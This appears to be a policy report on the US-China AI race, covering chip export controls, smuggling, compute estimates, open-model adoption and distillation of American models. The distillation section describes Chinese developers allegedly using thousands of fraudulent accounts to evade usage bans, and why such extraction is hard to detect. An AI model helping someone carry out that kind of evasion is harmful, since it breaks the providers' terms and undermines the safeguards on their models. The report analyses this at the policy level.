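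Moonshot's *Kimi K3* announcement (2026) puts the combined gain from its new design, data and training methods at about 2.5 times, compared with Kimi K2 a year earlier. The company's own figure is well below the sixfold average that Ho and colleagues estimated, although the two may not cover the same improvements. Kimi K3 also uses more than three times as many active parameters as K2, so training on each token took more than three times the compute. DeepSeek's main training phase took about three times as many operations for V4 Pro as for V3. Good engineering has helped Chinese companies get more out of their chips, but both Moonshot and DeepSeek still needed much more compute for each new generation.

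There is also no sign that American laboratories lack these techniques. They publish too little for outsiders to compare, and they can read the Chinese reports. AI may also be making such skills more common. For example, Moonshot had an early version of Kimi K3 do most of the optimisation of the low-level code that runs on its chips.

### Distillation

In distillation, developers send questions to a strong "teacher" model, collect its answers, discard the bad ones and train their own "student" model on the rest. The original technique also used the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word, but companies seldom release these for closed models, so outsiders work mostly with finished text. They can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers or plan a task for the student. Distillers pay for their queries but not for the research behind the answers, which the American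 company funded. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query many times.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. These cases show that training on the output of US models is common and fairly open. They are weaker evidence about flagship models, because they involve small projects and older US models.

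The American laboratories allege distillation on a much larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, from February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress that month. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web.

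Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service, which makes it a breach of contract for their customers. Using false identities to get around a ban is harder to defend. When American officials raised distillation at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called it a standard technique, according to Reuters. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

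A laboratory has trouble detecting distillation because the individual requests look ordinary. A software company may also send thousands of programming questions a day. A distiller can spread its requests over many accounts or buy access through resellers, and by the time a pattern emerges it already has the data. The finished model provides little proof either. Some Chinese models have identified themselves as ChatGPT or Claude, but the web is full of text from those models, and any developer that trains on web pages will pick some of it up. A Chinese paper that mentions distillation may also be describing a developer's use of its own models. DeepSeek, for example, built V4 by training separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, then distilling them into one.

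An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have an interest in their answer. Looking at what distillation could plausibly have done gives better evidence than these accounts.

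The volumes are small compared with the main phase of training. If each of Moonshot's alleged exchanges ran to 5,000 tokens, they would total 17 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the text DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro. They could still be very valuable in later training, where a few thousand good examples can change how a model works through a problem. The true total may also be higher, because Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected.

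The timing is also evidence against distillation as the main cause. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, so Moonshot had little time to use the outputs of the model K3 came closest to matching. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 also beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks, which is hard to achieve by distillation alone. But Epoch's broader index placed K3 level with OpenAI models from February and March, whose outputs had been available to train on for months. Distillation could also explain Chinese models' weaker results on some private tests, but tuning for public benchmarks would explain them equally well.

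The evidence fits the Chinese developers' account better than the American official's. Distillation can train a model to answer more like Claude, but engineers still have to work out for themselves how to balance 896 experts across a cluster of chips. Distillation probably shortens the lag by making later training cheaper and faster, though nobody outside the companies can say by how many months.

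*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) points out that Chinese and American developers borrow from each other, though the Americans who build on Chinese open models have permission to do so.

### Learning from each other

Chinese laboratories compete hard for customers but share many of their designs. Moonshot's Kimi K2 closely resembled DeepSeek-V3, and Kimi K3 still uses DeepSeek's way of compressing attention records and its split between shared and specialised experts. DeepSeek, in turn, adopted Muon for V4, a training method by the American researcher Keller Jordan that Moonshot had adapted for large models. It also modified a ByteDance scheme for connecting a model's layers. Moonshot published parts of its infrastructure code with Kimi K3, including tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3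 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

When Chinese companies publish their methods, they save one another from repeating the same work, which matters more when chips are scarce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep most comparable work secret from one another, so they probably repeat many experiments. But they can read everything the Chinese companies publish, while sharing little in return. Openness therefore helps the Chinese laboratories keep pace as a group, but it doesn't give them methods that the Americans can't use.

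Some of the shared knowledge comes from American research. The running summary in Kimi K3 builds on Gated DeltaNet, a method that researchers at MIT and Nvidia had published.

### People, money and electricity

China trains a large share of the world's AI researchers. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. At that time, therefore, America gained the most from Chinese education. The backgrounds of DeepSeek's researchers suggest this may be changing. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied more than 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that over half had never studied or worked outside China. A company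 that can recruit this way depends much less on foreign training or on persuading emigrants to return.

Chinese laboratories have much less private money than American ones. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because it leaves out what large companies spend from their own profits. Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, and DeepSeek long relied on the hedge fund it grew out of. The state also contributes through subsidised computing, local grants and a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan set up in 2025. That fund is small next to the leading American companies' budgets, so state money does not convincingly explain how Chinese laboratories keep up.

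A follower also needs less money. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the training of DeepSeek-V3 at 2.788 million hours of chip time, or $5–6 million. That sum covers only the final training run, not salaries, failed experiments or the purchase of the chips, so it badly understates the cost of running such a laboratory.

Electricity is China's clearest material advantage. In 2024 the country generated more than twice as much as the United States. It added about 429 gigawatts of generating capacity that year, according to its National Energy Administration, while American developers added about 49. Much of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce well below their rated capacity on average, but the difference is still very large. American companies often wait years to connect a large data centre to the grid.

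Cheap electricity has probably done little so far for the quality of Chinese models. If each of the chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 drew 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the run used about 4 gigawatt-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost roughly $300,000, or 5–6% of the run's estimated cost. Cheap power can't replace missing chips, but it becomes more useful as China deploys more of its own chips, which need more electricity for the same work, and as serving customers takes up a larger share of computing.

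### What would remain if American laboratories shut the door

If American laboratories published less, little would change at first, since they already keep their most valuable methods secret. Even if they also managed to block distillation, Chinese companies would still have their own published designs, engineers and electricity. University research would stay open unless governments restricted that too. Chinese developers could also still see what American products can do and learn from that what is worth attempting. OpenAI kept the training of o1 secret, yet DeepSeek released a comparable reasoning model about four months after o1's first preview.

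Blocking distillation would hurt more, though the damage would vary by field. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so a model can improve through reinforcement learning without learning from a stronger model. Legal drafting and business advice can't be checked this way, so Chinese companies would have to pay experts for examples or rely on weaker models. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that heavy use of distillation could stifle original work, so losing it might push some laboratories to be more inventive.

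If, for example, the annual improvement in Chinese methods fell from sixfold to fourfold while American methods kept improving sixfold, and neither side's compute changed, China's lag would grow by nearly three months each year. That would matter a great deal over several years, but Chinese laboratories would still be making rapid progress.

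## Have export controls slowed China?

Export controls have probably slowed China, though by months rather than years. China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and American limits on chips and chipmaking machines are a large part of the reason. Chinese companies have reduced the effect by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and buying more from Huawei. A simple calculation suggests that even a severe chip shortage would set a laboratory back by less than a year, so the controls may be working even though, as critics point out, Chinese models are only months behind.

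### How the chip rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, administers the rules. It rates a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send China any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and for some weaker chips. BIS refuses nearly all applications under a "presumption of denial", but exporters have a real chance of approval under "case-by-case review".

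Chip companies design products to fit under the thresholds. Nvidia made the H20 for China with a TPP of only about 2,400. Its fast memory still made it good at running models for customers, because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when the United States began to require licences for them, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

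Other rules make it harder for China to produce equivalent chips itself. The densest chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and it can't sell them to China. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory that sit beside a processor and feed it data. American law applies to many foreign products because their makers use American technology.

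The first of these controls dates from 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The US government has since tightened and loosened them several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad limits on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| October 2023 | Tighter thresholds, which catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fit the first rule |
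| December 2024 | Limits on HBM and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, which the government never enforced |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restrictions, and China then restricts H20 imports |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 |
| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |

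The H200 decision came with many conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer B300, with a TPP of about 54,000, doesn't. An exporter must certify that American customers won't have to wait longer for their chips and that shipments to China won't exceed half of the product's shipments to American users. An American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment.

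### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the AI computing power in the country.

The estimate combines two methods. One starts with court cases and press investigations of chips leaving the legal supply chain, then adjusts for undiscovered cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their typical sales. The two methods give similar totals, 530,000 and 700,000, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia hardware to a front company.

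Customs records provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Renting chips abroad was mostly legal until November 2026. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes guidance from June that required a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere outside the United States. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips from someone else's data centre. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors after it was founded in 2023.

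The Commerce Department moved against such rentals on 16 November 2026. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that, unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of BIS. A week earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, which American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips.

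The rule took effect on 19 November. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H200s, which would have taken five months to complete the main training run of DeepSeek-V3. BIS counts linked data centres as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between connected buildings.

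A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. This would be of little use for training a large model, which needs its chips close together, but it could work for running models for customers. The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, and officials will find it hard to tell from outside what a rented chip is being used for.

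The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because someone might divert them. Shipments to American companies' own facilities there are exempt if the exporters file reports.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is indirect because the chips are already in place, but operators that want Nvidia's next generation of chips have good reason to take it seriously. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was premature when he said on 20 November that remote access "has been curtailed" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

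### How much computing power does China have?

Epoch AI estimates from customs data that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding the 660,000 H100-equivalents from the smuggling estimate raises the Chinese total to about 1.9 million, compared with about 5 million for Google alone. This brings the Chinese share to 8–9% of the world's stock, which is fairly consistent with the customs-based estimate.

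ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, working backwards from what Chinese companies seem to need. The author describes this method as less precise than counting chips. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave a much higher estimate, putting China's share of world computing capacity at 21%, according to Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, but that figure covers computing in general.

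The best available estimate of China's share of AI computing power is a tenth. Chinese companies can use somewhat more than that, because Epoch AI's estimates leave out chips they rent abroad.

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei would thus produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, though the figure could be as high as 6%.

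Memory is the main bottleneck for Huawei's AI chip production. Much of that production has so far relied on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of these parts in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11%.

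Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much power the buildings could use and estimated that they could hold chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed in depth were likely to match or slightly exceed that, but the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has 14 times as much computing power.

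### Why has China bought so few H200s?

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so delivering all the approved chips would have given China at least as much computing power as Huawei's whole output for the year.

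In July the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite the export approvals, and it described earlier shipments as limited. There is no public count of those shipments.

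AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders from the Chinese", who he said were trying to build their own chips and were "probably many years behind". He is right that China bought few, but this is poor evidence that its companies don't want the chips. Nvidia and AMD may have applied to sell more than they expected to, but they would hardly have applied to sell 3.4 million without interested customers. Chinese buyers have also paid perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips. Beijing is more likely holding its companies back, as it did when it restricted imports of the H20.

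Independent estimates broadly support Bessent's other claim. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will stay around four years behind Nvidia until 2030 in both chip performance and total computing power produced. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts that Huawei's output will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even under deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's factories.

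The gap is narrower for some uses. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the better version of Huawei's Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei could therefore be fairly competitive at running models for users, if it could get enough memory to make the chips.

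### The case that the controls work

Supporters of the controls point to signs that Chinese companies are short of chips. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions in July 2026, the month it launched Kimi K3, which suggests that it had no spare capacity. American companies also ration their services when demand is high, so this doesn't prove much on its own, but it fits the other evidence. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that the company had received an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to some 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. That is a small fraction of what a leading American laboratory uses.

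A chip shortage also does harm that benchmarks don't measure, because chips used for experiments can't serve paying customers. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Lower prices explain part of that gap, but the shortage also limits how much these companies can sell.

The controls could also matter more in the future, because without them Chinese companies could buy far more chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated before the H200 decision that unrestricted sales of that chip would shrink the American advantage in computing power to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range is wide because it is unclear how much China would buy.

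### The case that they fail or backfire

Critics argue that four years of controls have not stopped Chinese laboratories from staying within months of the frontier. They also argue that the controls have given Huawei and its Chinese rivals a protected home market.

The second point has good support. Chinese suppliers' share of the domestic AI chip market passed 50% in 2026 (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Deng expected Huawei and Cambricon to dominate the country's AI servers (2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). More sales bring Chinese chipmakers money, experience and programmers who write software for their products, all of which Nvidia loses.

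Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of China's AI computing power during 2025, partly because official Nvidia exports had paused. Huawei's larger share of the Chinese market doesn't mean that China has more computing power, and China's share of the world total has fallen over time. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls, and it restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chip after Washington had allowed them again. The controls have probably strengthened a policy that China would have pursued anyway.

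The argument from the short lag is weaker than it looks. Suppose that controls cut a laboratory's training compute by a factor of r, while the frontier's effective compute (operations multiplied by gains in efficiency) grows by a factor of g each year. The laboratory then falls behind by an extra

months of lag = 12 × log r / log g.

If methods improve sixfold and the largest training runs double in size each year, their combined annual growth factor, g, is 12. Halving a laboratory's compute then adds about three months to its lag, cutting it to a third adds about five, and cutting it to a tenth adds about eleven. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 was four to six months behind, which is compatible with controls having deprived Chinese laboratories of half or more of the compute they would otherwise have had.

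A lag of a few months is also compatible with controls that have done much less, because American companies had a lead and far more money before the controls began. The calculation assumes that extra compute is equally useful to everyone, and the sixfold figure is very uncertain. Still, the lag can't show that the controls failed, since controls that worked well would produce about the same lag.

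### What evidence would settle it?

The November rule is an unusually good test of whether rented chips matter to Chinese laboratories. If they do, the companies that relied on them should raise prices, limit use or delay their next models after the February deadline. If none of this happens, companies may be evading the rule, or they may never have rented many chips. Rental prices inside China would help tell these explanations apart, because a shortage should push them well above prices elsewhere, while successful evasion would keep them close.

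Training records would be even more useful. If the best Chinese models of 2027 use far less compute than American models of similar quality, Chinese companies are making up for scarce chips with better methods. If the models use about as much, the companies are getting chips despite the controls. DeepSeek publishes enough to estimate its compute, but most American laboratories don't, so outsiders can make only a rough comparison.

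Huawei's output in 2027 and 2028 will help show whether the controls backfire. Epoch AI's forecast of about 1% of Nvidia's output assumes that Huawei has no foreign memory and that Chinese memory makers expand as expected. If those memory makers expand much faster, the critics will have a stronger case, but they would still have to show that American controls caused the expansion.

### Controls on models

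The United States has also tried to control the models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, added a control on the weights of closed models. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The government never enforced the control, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the threshold, according to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, so the control would not have covered them.

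A more forceful step came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, even though an executive order from the same month disclaims any licensing requirement. The 19-day withdrawal can't have done much to the gap with China, but it showed that Washington is willing to use export law to take a commercial model off the market.

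China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. The Ministry of Commerce's draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

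Models already published, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, would therefore stay available. New weights are not public until release, so a company could need a licence before publishing a model that used a listed technology. That would give Beijing a say in which Chinese models the rest of the world can download. The process has partly begun. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

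### What researchers may share

Export controls can apply to knowledge as well as goods. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export even inside the United States. Sending unpublished software to a company on the Entity List, such as Z.ai, generally requires a licence. Violations can lead to large fines or prison, so researchers who are unsure of the limits have a strong incentive to share nothing.

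American rules generally exempt published research, and China's draft rules would do the same. Researchers in the two countries can therefore freely exchange published papers on how to detect deception in a model, as well as open-source testing tools.

The exemption is less helpful for the most sensitive safety work. Suppose an American laboratory finds a way to make its model explain how to produce a dangerous virus, and suspects that Chinese models have the same weakness. Publishing the method would help people who want to produce such a virus, so the laboratory would want to tell the Chinese developers privately. But a private exchange would lack the protection that publication gives, so the laboratory might need a licence to send the details. Detailed tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for protecting model weights raise the same problem. A Chinese laboratory with a similar discovery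 would face the same choice if its work fell under the 23 listed technologies.

The chip rules are less of an obstacle. Many safety experiments need far fewer than 760 H200s, so Chinese and foreign researchers could still run them together, for example in a Singapore data centre, without reaching the new limit.

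## Which countries use Chinese AI, and how have governments responded?

Chinese models are very popular with programmers who choose their own models, but American chatbots still dominate among the general public. The Chinese share of worldwide use ranges from under a tenth to over half, depending on the measure. Governments have mostly restricted Chinese apps on official devices without restricting the downloadable models. Few countries have chosen between Chinese and American AI, and some run Chinese models on American chips.

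### Downloads, traffic and visits

Hugging Face (2026), the American company that runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, reported in March that Chinese models had made up 41% of downloads over the past year, more than any other country's.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. Automated software-testing systems repeatedly download the same small models. Half of all downloads in 2025 were of models with no more than about 400 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3. The most downloaded model in late 2025 was a ByteDance model for captioning videos, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Download counts also leave out closed models, including the best American ones.

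Altering someone else's model to make a new version, called a derivative, takes more effort than downloading it. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, and more derivatives of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined. But about half the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads, so many of these derivatives probably have almost no users.

OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to hundreds of different models, publishes how many tokens each model handles. Chinese open models' share rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30% in 2025, averaging 13% for the year, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025). For the week ending 22 November 2026, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives 111 trillion tokens for Chinese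 models and 19 trillion for American ones, out of 210 trillion. These national totals apparently cover only the nine most-used models, so Chinese models handled at least 53% of all tokens, including 31% by a single DeepSeek model, and American models handled at least 9%. The remaining 38% is not broken down by country.

OpenRouter's data exclude requests that go straight to a developer, through a cloud platform or to a company's own servers. Its customers are also unusually ready to switch suppliers, since a company that is happy with one has little need for a router. Token counts also don't measure spending. In April 2026 the most expensive models, which cost 10 to 30 times as much as cheap ones, still accounted for most of the spending on OpenRouter, according to Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026). On Vercel, a similar service, open models from all countries handled nearly a third of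 requests in June, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

Among the general public, however, American models are far more popular. Luong cites a RAND study in which they received 93% of visits to the leading American and Chinese AI websites in August 2025. In December, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek had 451 million. These figures are a year old and don't cover use of the models through other software.

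Few sources break use down by country. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had about 89% of the chatbot market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and that its use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in any of these four countries, so DeepSeek's share there is weak evidence of how it would do in open competition. Its use in Africa is better evidence that a free product can win users on its merits.

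### What American companies do with the models

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports figures that Airbnb and DoorDash gave to congressional investigators. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so figures for spending on Chinese developers miss this kind of use.

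Airbnb says its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). A US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

About 16–24% of American start-ups build on Chinese models, based on estimates by Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He said that 20–30% of start-ups use open models, and that 80% of those build on Chinese ones. The 80% figure is widely repeated, including by Luong, as if it applied to all American start-ups.

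Price explains much of the appeal of Chinese models. In January 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. By September the best open model was three points behind the leading closed one at 60% of the price, according to a Mozilla report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. But in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost as much as GPT-6.1 Sol.

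The discount on China's best models has shrunk, and the bargains are now among smaller models. The four most-used Chinese models on OpenRouter in late November all had "Flash" in their names, a label for small, fast versions. This fits Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), which describes businesses using cheap models for routine coding, summaries and customer service and saving expensive ones for their hardest problems.

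### Why give the models away?

Luong describes China's open release of models as a strategy built on two feedback loops. In the first, laboratories publish models, other developers adapt them, and everyone builds on the best results. DeepSeek, for example, used R1 to train a version of Qwen that it said outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini. In the second, Chinese factories, logistics companies and robot makers use small, adapted models and collect data that are not available on the web. These data improve the models, which leads more factories to install them. American chip controls mainly affect the training of large models, so Luong argues that they do not address the second loop.

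The evidence is much stronger for the first loop than for the second. Chinese developers had released 32 open models by 2022 and 337 by 2025, and Chinese laboratories clearly build on each other's work. For the second loop, Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection reduced equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. The inspection system is useful, but this example doesn't show that factory data are improving China's models. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has complained that the country's good data are "fragmented and scattered".

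Foreign users also contribute less to the first loop than the download figures suggest. Developers don't automatically receive usage data from models running on someone else's servers, so Alibaba learns little or nothing from Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges. Alibaba benefits only when outsiders publish their improvements.

Luong leaves open whether China chose this approach or resorted to it because it lacked chips. The House committees believe the aim is to make customers dependent. As evidence, they quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who recommend combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". On this view, Chinese companies accept losses now, with state support, and will raise prices once customers can't easily leave.

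Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed fits that account, as do the stricter licences on some newer Chinese models. But both fit a business explanation equally well, because a developer earns nothing when Airbnb or DoorDash runs its weights for free, and it still has to pay for the next model. The committees also note reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which would be harder to explain commercially.

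It is unclear how hard it is for users to switch away from an open model. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but Hugging Face reports that developers engage with an open model for about six weeks on average before moving on. Most users could probably switch quickly if another developer offered a model of similar quality and price.

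### The American debate over restrictions

The Trump administration has several times considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding more Chinese laboratories to the Entity List and drafted supply-chain rules aimed at their models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The White House considered requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all of these plans. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, when Kimi K3 gave supporters of restrictions a new argument.

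The Entity List would be a weak tool for this purpose, because someone who downloads a published file supplies nothing to its developer. Z.ai is already on the list, yet its GLM-5.3-Flash was the third most-used model on OpenRouter in late November 2026. Cooper (2026), in *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*, notes that a direct ban could conflict with the First Amendment, because American courts have treated publishing computer code as a form of speech.

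David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". A ban on Chinese models would help OpenAI and Anthropic by removing many of their cheapest rivals. Their arguments therefore deserve close examination, but their commercial interest doesn't show that Chinese models are safe.

The US government has so far preferred to discourage the use of Chinese models. The White House's voluntary testing framework leaves out open models, according to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026). A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). By mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning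 Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) identifies procurement bans as one of the main substitutes for listing.

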